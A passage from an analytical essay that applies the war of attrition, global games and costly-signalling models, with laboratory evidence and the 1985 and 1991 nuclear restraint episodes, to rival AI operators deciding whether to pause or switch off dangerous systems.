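The argument works backwards from the end. In an invented example, a market can support ten plants today and one fewer each year. One firm owns six plants and the other owns two. They start to lose money when the market can no longer support eight plants. Two years later the market can't support even six, so the large firm would have to leave even if it were alone. The small firm could then make a profit for another four years. If those profits outweigh two years of losses, the small firm will hold out. The large firm can foresee this,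 so it leaves as soon as the losses begin.

Economies of scale can reverse the order of exit, but Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples suggest that the large firm would need a surprisingly big cost advantage. In *The Devolution of Declining Industries*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1990) found that if firms can close part of their capacity, the large one shrinks first until it is as small as its rival. The evidence from real industries is mixed. In *Exit from Declining Industries*, Lieberman (1990) examined 30 chemical products and found that most of the firms that left were small. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close.

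The market for AI is growing, so the point about size probably doesn't carry over. The argument depends on both sides foreseeing a date by which one of them would have to stop anyway. In the chicken example, a side stops whatever its rival does once the harm to itself, h, exceeds its gain from running alone, g. If both sides expect the leader's h to exceed its g next year, the laggard has good reason to hold out until then, and the leader gains little by delaying its own stop.

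### When each firm knows only its own costs

Firms rarely know how long a rival can afford to continue. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) model two firms that each know their own costs but not their rival's. As time passes, each firm becomes more pessimistic, because a rival with high costs would probably have left already. Fudenberg and Tirole also assume that a few firms have costs so low that they would never leave. This assumption rules out all equilibria except one, in which the firm with higher costs leaves first.

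In *War of Attrition* (2013), Oprea, Wilson and Zillante tested the model in a laboratory. They had 190 people play 20 rounds each, with a new partner every time. Both partners started a round in the same market, where each earned 100 points a second. Either could leave for good, and the one who stayed then earned 400. In half the sessions, a player who left earned an amount drawn at random for each player in each round. Players knew their own amount and the range it came from, but not their partner's. Each round had a 1% chance of ending every second.

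A player who could earn 250 points a second outside the shared market gave up 150 points a second by staying in it. If the partner left, the player would gain 150 points a second for an expected 100 seconds, or 15,000 points. Staying another second was therefore worthwhile only if the partner had at least a 1% chance of leaving in that second. A player who could earn 350 points a second outside needed that chance to be at least 5%, and so should have left sooner.

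Oprea and colleagues analysed the last ten rounds of each session, leaving out rounds that ended too early to test the prediction. The player with more to gain by leaving left first in 76% of pairs, and the other player did in 18%. In the remaining 6%, the round ended before anyone left. When the two players' gains from leaving were far apart, the predicted player left first almost every time. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero, although nobody could have solved the model's equations during play.

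The outside amounts ranged from 95 to 405 in half the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the others. A player with an outside amount below 100 should never leave, and about 2% of players in the narrow range and 14% in the wide range had such amounts. Players in the wide range gave up sooner, as the model predicts, because they were more likely to face someone who would never leave. Whether the cost of staying took the form of missed earnings or a direct loss made no significant difference.

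Other experiments fit the theory less well. Oprea and colleagues cite a three-player game with full information in which the person who should have given way did so only 41% of the time. The players in their own experiment also had advantages that AI operators lack: they knew exactly what each second cost them, and they had ten rounds of practice before the rounds that were analysed. For an AI operator, the main downside of waiting is a risk that may go unnoticed until the disaster happens.

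### Two systems that are dangerous only together

The following model, another illustration made for this text, applies the war of attrition to such a risk. Two rivals run systems that can cause a catastrophe only while both are on, like two automated military systems that might escalate against each other. (The letters v and L had other meanings in earlier models.) The assumptions are these:

- While both systems run, a catastrophe arrives at a constant rate r and costs each side L.
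- A side that stops gets 0 and never restarts. Its rival sees this at once and wins v by running on safely.
- Both sides know these numbers and have the same stakes. They value the future as much as the present, and nothing else they gain or lose depends on how long they wait.

As in chicken, there is one equilibrium in which only A stops, another in which only B does, and a symmetric one in which each side stops at random, here at a constant rate, q. During a short time t, a side that waits risks an expected loss of rLt and has a chance qt of winning v. If the expected gain were larger than the loss, neither side would stop, and if it were smaller, neither would wait. So the two must be equal:

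qv = rL, which gives q = rL/v.

The standoff ends when A stops, B stops or the catastrophe happens. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is its share of the three rates added together:

r / (r + 2rL/v) = v / (v + 2L).

This chance is one in three if L equals v, one in nine if L is four times v, and about one in 20 if L is ten times v.

The rate r has cancelled out. With L four times v and a catastrophe rate of 10% a year, each side stops at a rate of 40% a year, and the standoff lasts about 13 months on average. If the catastrophe rate is 10% a month, the standoff lasts about five weeks on average. A higher catastrophe rate makes waiting more dangerous, so both sides stop sooner, and the total risk stays at one in nine.

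This requires both sides to know the rate and be able to act quickly. If instead neither government can reach any decision in less than six months, the chance of a catastrophe before either can act is about 5% at a rate of 10% a year, and 45% at 10% a month. A higher rate is therefore much worse for slow institutions, even if they would eventually make the right choice.

Waiting also reduces each side's expected gain to zero. When L is four times v, each side has a 4/9 chance of winning v and a 1/9 chance of losing 4v, which average to zero, the same as stopping on the first day. If they had tossed a coin to decide who stops, each would have expected v/2.

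We can also apply this model to the earlier case in which it took both systems to cause a catastrophe. A side got 4 by running alone, −6 by stopping alone and −10 in a catastrophe. Outlasting the rival is therefore worth 10 more than stopping, while a catastrophe is only 4 worse than stopping. The chance of catastrophe is 10/18, or 56%, and each side averages −6, although a joint shutdown would have given both 0.

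Dependence makes the standoff more dangerous for the same reason. Suppose v is 1, L is 4, and a side that stops loses 1 because its users rely on the system. Outlasting the rival is now 2 better than stopping, and catastrophe is only 3 worse than stopping, so the chance of catastrophe rises from one in nine to one in four.

### Unequal stakes and stubborn rivals

Let v be 1 for both sides, and let A lose 8 and B lose 4 in a catastrophe. In the equilibrium with random stopping, B must stop at the rate 8r to keep A indifferent, while A stops at the rate 4r. A therefore wins twice as often as B, although A has more to lose by waiting. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this kind of equilibrium "quirky". In the laboratory, by contrast, the player with more to lose by waiting usually left first.

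There are also theoretical reasons to distrust it. In *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021) consider firms that base their decisions only on current market conditions, which fluctuate at random. If the firms' payoffs from leaving differ even slightly, the equilibrium with random stopping disappears. In the remaining equilibria, one firm leaves without a wasteful contest. But if the difference is small, either firm could be the one that leaves, so rivals who disagree about which of them should stop could still both keep running.

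Myatt addresses that problem by assuming a small chance that a player will fight forever. The side that seems weaker at the start then almost always leaves at once, even if it is actually stronger. The exit is instant only if that chance is tiny, and evenly matched rivals may still fight. But the result gives each side a reason to spend effort on looking determined rather than on measuring the danger.

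Such a reputation can have a large effect in the illustration. With L still at four times v and r at 10% a year, suppose each side at first sees a 10% chance that the other will never stop. The longer the standoff lasts, the more likely this seems. After about 5.8 years without a catastrophe, any side that was willing to stop has done so, and only a stubborn side is still running. Now suppose that B still sees a 10% chance that A is stubborn, but A sees only a 1% chance that B is. B would need twice as long to convince A, so in equilibrium B stops on the first day with a probability of 90%. This large advantage to A helps to explain the appeal of visibly giving up the power to stop. If both sides really are stubborn, however, the catastrophe is certain.

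With more than two sides, each can also hope that someone else will act. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for everyone, but ends up worse off than the others. Suppose five identical rivals each run one system, and a catastrophe can happen only while all five systems are running. Each rival has four others who might stop first, so each stops at only a quarter of the rate it would if there were two rivals. When L is four times v, the chance of catastrophe rises from one in nine with two rivals to one in six with five.

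In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), groups of 3 to about 100 people played the volunteer's dilemma once. People were less likely to volunteer when it cost more, but only in the smallest groups. How much AI operators would lose by stopping may therefore be a better guide to what they would do when there are two or three of them than when there are many.

### When the last running system is still dangerous

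The prize v depends on the remaining system being safe. Suppose instead that this system has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe by itself, and that L is still four times v. The side that outlasts its rival then expects to gain only 0.2v, and the side that stopped expects to lose 0.8v even though its own system is off. Stopping first is less attractive, so both sides wait longer, and the total chance of catastrophe is about 31%.

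If the chance is above 25%, outlasting the rival has a negative expected payoff. The last side running would switch off too, so neither side gains by waiting. The war of attrition then becomes an assurance game, in which both sides should stop immediately if each can see the other stop and trusts it to recognise the danger.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race of this kind, in which one firm is enough to cause the disaster. They begin with the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both men meant what they said, they have the preferences of players in an assurance game.

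In this model, which came out shortly before *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms develop technology at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's level of technology, and ends once both have stopped. At some level, a firm would stop even if it expected its rival to get no further. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond this level, because either can stop there knowing that the other will do the same.

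When news of a stop arrives late, each firm would rather stop second. The first to stop falls behind while the other continues, and both remain exposed to disaster. If the news is slow enough, there is one equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster and another in which they stop. If the news is fast, both firms go past the safe stopping point by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

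How fast news must arrive to rule out an endless race depends on how bad the race is. In the paper's main example, stopping together is worth 10 times the current rate of profit, and racing forever is worth about 1.2 times that rate. An endless race is then an equilibrium only if news takes, on average, at least 15 times as long to arrive as the disaster does. Even poor monitoring is enough here, because a firm has so little to lose by stopping first.

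Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger, and that news takes twice as long as the disaster on average. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these results:

| Belief that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Either stop at once or race until disaster |
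| Above 17% | May still delay, but an endless race becomes less likely as trust rises |

At 50% trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. These low requirements come from an example in which the danger is extreme. If the disaster rate were 40% lower and nothing else changed, every equilibrium would be a race to disaster unless trust was at least 38%.

When trust is low, faster news that the other firm has stopped does not always help. If each firm is only 8% confident that the other is rational, the two can stop together when news takes three times as long to arrive as the disaster, but not when it takes equally long, because each would then rather keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. When news takes half as long, stopping first becomes worthwhile. An improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement to stop on a fixed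 date, unless it were large enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

Stopping in this model is closer to a permanent pause than to switching off, because the danger comes only from developing the technology, not from using it. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built, at no further risk. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after development ends. In that case, a firm stops only if the next step would raise its profits by less than the increase in risk divided by the sum of its discount rate and the existing risk. Suppose the discount rate is 5% and the next step adds one percentage point of risk. With an existing risk of 5%, the firm stops if the step would raise profits by less than 10%. With an existing risk of 15%, it stops only if the step would raise them by less than 5%. A more dangerous existing system leaves the firm with less to lose, so it is willing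 to develop the technology further. Switching off would remove the existing risk, but also the profits the firm was trying to protect.

If firms can restart after stopping, each can threaten to resume. That threat may lead them to race past the level at which they would otherwise have stopped, or it may persuade them to stop earlier. Fudenberg and Koh's results for a permanent stop therefore apply best to an operator that has deleted its model or dismantled its data centre.

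## Experiments on coordination when each side has its own uncertain warning

In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, both firms know where the safety threshold is. Real operators would learn about a danger separately, from their own tests, staff and incident logs, and each would see only part of the evidence. An operator in an assurance game then has to judge both how dangerous the systems are and whether its rival has noticed the danger.

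Suppose g = 4 and c = 6 in the assurance game, and both firms' systems have the same fault, so h is the same for both. A estimates from its tests that h is 4.5. If both firms knew that h was 4.5, a joint shutdown would be an equilibrium, and A should stop if it were at least 75% confident that B would stop too. But if B estimates from its own tests that h is 3.9, B will keep its system running whatever A does.

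More accurate tests reduce this doubt without removing it. Suppose each test is off by at most 0.1, so the two results differ by at most 0.2. If A sees 4.5, it knows that B saw at least 4.3. But if B saw 4.3, it must consider that A may have seen 4.1, and if A had seen 4.1, it would have to consider that B may have seen 3.9. Both firms know that h is above 4, but each can still worry about what the other thinks it knows.

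### From extreme warnings to a single cutoff

The theory of global games deals with this kind of doubt. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) defines a global game as one in which the payoffs are random and each player sees them with some error. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the argument with two investors, but it also applies to two firms deciding whether to switch off their AI.

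Assume that before seeing any evidence, each firm considers every value of h equally likely, which statisticians call a diffuse prior. Each firm then gets a warning, an estimate of h whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The argument starts with the most extreme warnings:

1. A firm whose warning is below 4 runs, because running is dominant.
2. A firm whose warning is 4.2 sees a 39% chance that its rival's is below 4. It can therefore be at most 61% confident that the rival will stop, but it needs to be 90% confident, so it runs. The same reasoning covers every warning below 4.49.
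3. Since firms with warnings below 4.49 run, a firm with a warning below 4.73 can't be confident enough either. The next steps raise the limit to 4.86 and 4.92, and it approaches 5.
4. A firm whose warning is above 6 stops, because stopping is dominant. The same reasoning in reverse lowers this limit to 5.51, 5.27 and 5.14, and it also approaches 5.

The only strategy that survives is to run if the warning is below 5 and stop if it is above 5. Smaller errors require more steps but lead to the same cutoff.

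We can also find the cutoff directly. A firm whose warning is exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees a 50% chance that the rival will stop. With the dependence cost included, stopping is better than running by h − g − d if the rival stops, and worse by c + d − h if the rival runs. The firm is indifferent when these are equal, which gives

h = (g + c)/2 + d.

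The cutoff is therefore halfway between g and c, plus the dependence cost. In this two-player game it is also the point at which joint shutdown becomes risk-dominant. With g = 4, c = 6 and d = 0, private warnings change the outcome as follows:

| Harm to the operator, h | Both know h, and each knows the other does | Each has its own, nearly exact warning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Both run | Both run |
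| 4 to 5 | Both run or both stop | Both run |
| 5 to 6 | Both run or both stop | Both stop |
| Above 6 | Both stop | Both stop |

At h = 4.5, both firms run and lose 4.5 each, although a joint shutdown would have been self-enforcing if both had known h. But private warnings can also help, because when h is between 5 and 6 they rule out the equilibrium in which both firms run. The harm to the rival, x, again has no effect on the choice. A dependence cost of 0.5 would raise the cutoff to 5.5.

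Few executives would reason through all these steps, but Morris and Shin point out that a much simpler rule gives the same answer. The firm takes its best estimate of the danger, treats the rival's two choices as equally likely, and does whatever is better on average. They also mention that van Damme compared the effect of such a "grain of doubt" to Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks, in which each side may strike because it fears that the other fears an attack.

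### Unequal rivals, states and single catastrophes

If the firms have different stakes, both stop when the confidence levels they require add up to less than 100%, according to a rule in the lecture slides *Global Games* (Oyama, 2024). In the earlier example where the leader's c is 9 and h is 5, these levels are 80% and 50%, which add up to 130%, so both run. The cutoff for h rises to about 5.4. At h = 5.2, the laggard keeps running because it expects the leader to run, although its own stakes haven't changed.

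The same method can narrow a result about states. In Roussel and colleagues' even race, two states are in an assurance game if the harm from a catastrophe, K, is between 1.59 and 8.86. Roussel and colleagues say the outcome in that range depends on diplomatic trust and signals of intention. If each state instead had its own nearly exact estimate of K, both would race below a cutoff of about 2.9 and pause above it, so they would pause in most of the range. This calculation uses Roussel and colleagues' assumption that both states put the chance of catastrophe at 15%. It applies to a pause, and the cutoff for a shutdown would be higher because a state would have more to lose by stopping alone.

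The argument requires that running is dominant for some warnings and stopping is dominant for others. If one running system is enough to cause the catastrophe, stopping is never dominant, so this condition isn't met. With g = 4 and c = 6, running is dominant at costs below 4, and we can still reason upwards from there to show that both firms run at costs below 10. But there is no cost at which stopping is dominant, so we can't reason downwards, and above 10 the firms may either stop or run.

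With five operators, the limit below which all of them run rises from 10 to 28 if one rival that keeps running is enough to cause the whole competitive loss. For an operator at the cutoff, the chance that all four rivals have stronger warnings is only one in five. As before, these results assume that the catastrophe leaves something to compete for.

### Groups of fifteen in the laboratory

Morris and Shin first applied the theory to currency crises, in 1998. Speculators who sell a currency profit only if enough others sell to force a devaluation, and each has its own information about how weak the currency is. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels turned this into an experiment with public and private information in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004).

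Heinemann's *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games* describes the 29 sessions, each with 15 students in Frankfurt or Barcelona. In most sessions, the students made 160 choices between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid Y points if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. When Y was higher, fewer students had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In the main version, nine were needed at Y = 44 and four at Y = 64.

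The risky option resembles switching off in an assurance game, and a high Y resembles a strong warning. In some sessions everyone saw Y. In the others, each student saw a private figure up to 10 points above or below it. The table gives the average cutoff above which students took the risk, so a lower figure means more cooperation:

| Safe payoff and number of people needed | Predicted, private figures | Observed, private figures | Observed, everyone sees Y | Best for the group |
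|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, fewer needed | 32.4 | 29.7 | 26.7 | 20 |
| 20, more needed | 41.8 | 41.8 | 37.6 | 20 |
| 50, fewer needed | 61.0 | 55.3 | 52.8 | 50 |
| 50, more needed | 66.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 50 |

More than 90% of students used a cutoff, and the cutoffs rose when the safe option paid more or when more people were needed, as the theory predicts. But in three of the four versions with private figures, students took the risk at lower figures than predicted. Other things being equal, cutoffs were 3.6 points higher with private figures than when everyone saw Y.

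When everyone saw Y, cutoffs varied no more between groups than when figures were private, even though theory allows several equilibria when Y is public. Students who saw Y behaved roughly as if each of the others had a 60% to 70% chance of taking the risk. In the shutdown example, a firm that was two-thirds confident that its rival would stop would itself stop at h = 4.67 rather than at 5. Heinemann and colleagues found the 60% to 70% range by fitting it to the results, so it describes the students' behaviour rather than predicting it.

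Success at an easier task seems to have helped. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001), an earlier version of the study, reports that groups who started with a safe payoff of 50 later had cutoffs about 5 points lower when it fell to 20. With a safe payoff of 50, students took the risk only when Y was high, so fewer of them had to cooperate. They may have learned to trust the group and kept that trust in the harder task. AI operators might likewise build trust by first agreeing to switch off systems that matter little to them. But no group settled on a cutoff that required more than 12 of its 15 members to cooperate, which is discouraging if a single running system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

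Students were more cautious when the stakes were higher. In one session where everyone saw Y, each point in two selected decisions was worth one euro. With a safe payoff of 20, the cutoff was about 47, compared with 38 in the ordinary sessions. Heinemann attributes this to risk aversion. One session is weak evidence, but the direction of the effect matters because an AI operator has far more at stake than a student.

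### Pairs with more and less accurate warnings

An experiment with pairs resembles two rivals more closely than one with groups of fifteen. Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, had 202 students play 50 rounds in fixed pairs. The risky option cost 18 points. It paid an amount that varied between rounds and averaged 50, but usually only if both players chose it. The safe option paid nothing. Some students saw the exact amount, while others saw it with a small, medium or large error. In some sessions, Szkup and Trevino also asked students what they thought the amount was and how likely their partner was to take the risk.

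| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff | Observed cutoff when asked about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several equilibria | 22.1 | Not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

The students' cutoffs were lowest when their private figures were most accurate. Over 77% of those who saw the exact amount used a cutoff of 18, the best possible for the pair. In theory, more accurate figures should instead have made the students more cautious here. A student with a poor private figure should rely on the average of 50, well above the cost of 18, and expect the partner to do the same. A student with an accurate figure should rely less on the average and, near the cutoff, be less sure what the partner will do.

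The students' stated beliefs suggest why. When the errors in their figures were small or medium, they estimated the amount about as well as the theory assumes. But they were too optimistic about their partner when their figures were accurate and too pessimistic when the figures were inaccurate. Szkup and Trevino found that several standard models of imperfect reasoning could not fully explain this pattern.

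If AI operators behaved in the same way, better evidence of danger would make a joint shutdown easier, even if each operator kept its evidence to itself. An operator with clear evidence would assume its rival saw the danger too. But while evidence about AI risk remains poor, operators may trust each other less than the theory implies.

Playing with the same partner for 50 rounds could have built trust, but Szkup and Trevino found similarly low cutoffs with accurate figures when students changed partners every round. A bigger difference from AI is that in both experiments, a player who chose the safe option got the same payoff whatever the others did, so students had no reason to suspect each other of luring them into the risk. AI operators might suspect this of each other.

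### What a public warning adds

Suppose a testing institute publishes its own estimate of h. Each firm learns something about the danger and also learns what its rival has read. In Morris and Shin's analysis, a public warning therefore affects a firm's choice more than an equally informative private one.

We can use their formulas to calculate the difference in the shutdown example. Let each firm's private warning have a standard error of 0.5 and the public report a standard error of 1. If the report's estimate of h is 4.5, a firm stops only if its own best estimate, after combining both sources, is above about 5.2. If the report's estimate is 5.5, that cutoff falls to about 4.8. A firm with a private warning of 5.3 that reads a report of 4.5 has a best estimate of 5.14. It would stop if that estimate came from private evidence alone, but it runs because the low report has probably reassured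 its rival too.

A more accurate report can bring back several equilibria. Suppose its standard error is also 0.5 and it estimates h at 5. In one equilibrium, the firms stop whenever their best estimates are above about 4.2, and in another, they stop only when their estimates are above about 5.8. Each firm has better evidence than before, but the outcome now depends on how each expects the other to react. They are likely to stop if both expect a report of 5 to cause alarm, and likely to run if both expect it to cause little reaction.

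People sometimes coordinate on public signals that contain no relevant information. In an experiment by Fehr and Heinemann, salient random signals moved players away from the risk-dominant equilibrium, and private but highly correlated signals could have a similar effect. A dramatic but irrelevant AI incident might therefore set off a joint shutdown, and a meaningless reassurance might prevent one.

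Heinemann also describes a 2013 experiment by Qu in which twelve people each decided whether to make an investment that would succeed only if enough of them joined in. In one version, they first announced their intentions, and everyone saw how many planned to invest. In another, they first traded assets whose value depended on whether the investment would succeed, and everyone saw the price. Both numbers helped people to coordinate, but compared with groups that had neither, those who saw the announcements did better and those who saw the price did worse, even though the price combined everyone's private evidence.

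### Shared and private incident reports

A government that warns each operator separately, as US officials warned Anthropic about Fable 5, could convince two operators of a danger without either knowing that the other had been warned. If both receive a report openly, each knows that the other has it too. Morris and Shin give a similar example from finance, where a conference call with hundreds of participants moves markets more than private briefings with the same content.

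In theory, a shared report helps at some levels of danger and hurts at others. If h is 4.5, private warnings lead both firms to run, while a shared, exact report makes a joint shutdown possible. If h is 5.5, private warnings lead both to stop, while the shared report makes joint running possible. The laboratory results favour sharing more, since groups in which everyone saw Y cooperated more in all four versions. But those groups also had exact figures, while the others had figures with errors. Szkup and Trevino's students cooperated almost as much with accurate private figures as with exact shared ones, so part of the benefit may have come from accuracy rather than sharing.

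Operators can't easily solve the problem by sharing their evidence. In Morris and Shin's investment example, players report their evidence honestly only if they gain nothing from persuading the other to invest while staying out themselves. In the shutdown game, a firm that plans to keep running does gain from persuading its rival to shut down, so it has a motive to exaggerate the danger, and its rival has reason to discount the report. Aumann's doubt about promises therefore applies to warnings too. Logs checked by an outside evaluator would be more convincing than a firm's own summary.

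Coordination may also improve when each side can see that the other has looked for evidence, even if it can't see what the other found. In Stangenberg and Xu's *You Know, So I Know!* (2025), people contributed to a shared project without knowing how much it needed to succeed. Letting them obtain private information raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. Letting them also see whether the other player had obtained information raised it by another 11 points, mainly when both players had done so. Two AI operators might get some of this benefit by letting evaluators confirm that each had run the same safety tests, while keeping the results secret.

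The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could provide shared warnings, but a message from one government to the other is not enough. The sender has to know that the other side received the message and took it seriously, and the receiver has to know that the sender knows this. A joint meeting where both sides' experts can examine the evidence would achieve this better than an unanswered message.

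People might respond differently even to evidence they share. In another experiment, Heinemann found that people kept using their private signals in a game where they gained only by matching each other, which prevented full coordination. An operator might similarly give too much weight to its own reassuring tests after reading an alarming public report.

### Why chicken is different

The steps that lead to a single cutoff work only if each side becomes more willing to stop as its rival becomes more likely to stop, whereas in chicken it becomes less willing. Suppose g = 6 and c = 4, and both firms plan to stop if their warnings are above 5. If warnings are accurate, a firm that sees 5.2 expects its rival to have seen nearly the same and to stop. The firm then does better to run, so it would not follow the plan.

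The plan can work if the warnings are less precise. If the standard error is above about 0.56, a firm that sees 5.2 is so unsure about its rival that it prefers to stop. Better evidence can therefore make it harder for two identical firms to follow a common rule in chicken, although it made cooperation easier in laboratory games like the assurance game. Heinemann and colleagues note a similar problem when firms decide whether to enter a market. If everyone else enters only when there is plenty of room, a firm may do better by entering when there is little room.

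van Damme and Carlsson's general result does cover some games of chicken, but it needs different information. Each firm must have a nearly exact warning about both firms' payoffs, and those payoffs must be able to vary separately. Suppose h is 5.5 for A and 5 for B. The risk-dominant equilibrium is then the one in which A stops and B runs, because A has more to lose by running against a running rival and less to gain by running alone. If the two firms are exactly alike, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, and the theory can't predict which firm will stop. A test that compares the two systems could then be more useful than one that measures how dangerous they both are.

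## Nuclear test moratoria, unilateral AI pauses and the problem of reassurance

Two operators can agree about how dangerous their systems are and still misread each other's intentions. Each may be willing to stop if the other does, yet mistake the other for an exploiter that would keep its own systems running to gain an advantage. Political scientists have long studied this problem because it can lead two peaceful states into an arms race or a war that neither wants.

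### How two willing sides end up running

A state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm as well. This is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis compared to a stag hunt in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that leaders tend to think their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so they interpret a rival's precautions as a sign of aggression rather than fear.

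Suppose A and B both have the assurance payoffs from before, with g = 4, c = 6 and h = 5. Each sees a 40% chance that the other is trustworthy, with these same payoffs, and a 60% chance that it is an exploiter. An exploiter suffers only 2 of harm from its own system, so it runs whatever the other does. Even if a trustworthy operator were certain to stop, A and B could each be only 40% confident that the other would stop, and each needs 50% to stop itself. Both run and get −5, although they would have got 0 if both had stopped.

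Neither side should learn anything from seeing the other keep running its AI, because trustworthy sides and exploiters both do so. But suppose A thinks its own good intentions are obvious, and so expects a trustworthy B to stop 80% of the time. When B keeps running, A's belief that B is trustworthy falls from 40% to about 12%. If B makes the same mistake about A, each ends up more suspicious than it began, although both were only protecting themselves.

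### What makes a signal convincing

Offensive realists think that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even peaceful ones end up competing. Others think that a peaceful state can always find a gesture risky enough to be believable but not too risky to make. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that two trustworthy players can reassure each other if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. An exploiter must therefore stand to lose more by sending the signal than it would gain by being trusted, while a trustworthy side must stand to lose less than it would gain.

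Suppose, for example, that everyone knows B is trustworthy, but B thinks there is only a 40% chance that A is, so both run. If A is trustworthy, it would gain 5 by winning B's trust, because both would then stop and A would get 0 rather than −5. If A is an exploiter, it would gain only 4, because B would stop while A kept running and got 2 rather than −2. A can therefore show B that it is trustworthy by publicly giving up something worth 4.5, since an exploiter would lose more than it gained by doing so. Both then stop.

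This fails if an exploiter has more to gain from running alone. With g = 7, an exploiter would gain 7 by winning B's trust, so it would give up more than would be worthwhile for a trustworthy A. B therefore can't tell the two apart by any sacrifice A makes.

Switching off first can still work, because an exploiter loses more by it than a trustworthy operator does. If the payoffs are yearly, a trustworthy A loses only 1 a year by having its system off while B runs (−6 rather than −5), because the system was doing it so much harm. An exploiter loses 4 a year (−6 rather than −2). If A wants B to join a shutdown for one year, having to stop first for just over 12 months would deter an exploiter with g = 4, and just over 21 months would deter one with g = 7. With either stop, a trustworthy A would lose less than 2 to gain 5.

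Good monitoring lets A reassure B with a shorter stop. If B would notice within a month that A had restarted, and would restart too, an exploiter could gain only a twelfth as much by deceiving B. A first stop of two months would then be enough to rule out both exploiters.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. Real audiences may be harder to convince. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments in which Americans considered the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal pushed opinions further apart.

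Even words can reassure a little. In Yoder and Spaniel's model (*Costly Concealment*, 2022), a state reassures its rival just by keeping up a cooperative public story, because a hostile state would have to go to some trouble to hide its real policy. Similarly, an AI company that promised restraint while racing would have to stop its employees from revealing it.

### The Soviet test halt and the withdrawals of 1991

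On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, its new leader, said the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. He extended it several times, although the United States carried out more than twenty tests during the halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after nearly nineteen months.

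On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its short-range ground-launched nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the withdrawal depend on it. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and the two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty.

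A test halt is like a pause in AI development, because existing weapons stay ready for use. The 1991 withdrawals were closer to switching AI off, because they removed deployed weapons.

The sacrifices were different, though neither was large enough to prove good intentions. The Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and could easily wait before testing again. If so, a state planning to exploit the other side's restraint might have made the same offer. Bush gave up whole classes of weapons, but many of them had lost their purpose when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, collapsed.

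The test halt was easier to check than the 1991 pledges, so ease of checking doesn't explain why only the pledges succeeded. Seismometers can detect most underground nuclear explosions, and in 1986 the Soviet Union let American scientists install some near its main test site in Kazakhstan. The 1991 pledges included no inspections, and outsiders have never been able to confirm how fully Russia kept them.

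Prior beliefs had changed much more. In 1985 American officials remembered that the Soviet Union had ended an earlier moratorium in 1961 at very short notice, with a large series of tests. By autumn 1991 it had left Afghanistan, cut its army and allowed the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall. Kydd uses Gorbachev's efforts at reassurance to illustrate the theory. Suppose a trustworthy state is twice as likely as an exploiter to make a gesture. The gesture would raise a rival's confidence that the state is trustworthy from 20% to 33%, or from 40% to 57%. If the rival needs 50% confidence to cooperate, the gesture succeeds only in the second case.

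The test halt did persuade some Americans. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for most tests as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. But many members already favoured arms control, and the administration didn't change its mind. This resembles the pattern in *Price of Peace*.

Mistrust may not have been the main obstacle in 1985, however. The administration said that the United States needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. If it meant this, running was its dominant strategy and no amount of reassurance would have helped. In 1991 both governments had another reason to act, because a failed coup in Moscow that August had raised the danger that the Soviet authorities would lose control of their warheads. This increased h, so Bush's withdrawal might have been worthwhile even if Gorbachev had not replied.

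Gorbachev's announcement in October 1991 also included a new one-year halt to nuclear tests. This time the United States followed, though slowly, with a moratorium that Congress imposed in autumn 1992. The gesture was much the same as in 1985, but the United States now trusted Moscow more and needed new warheads less, so we can't tell which change led it to follow.

### A model of promising restraint

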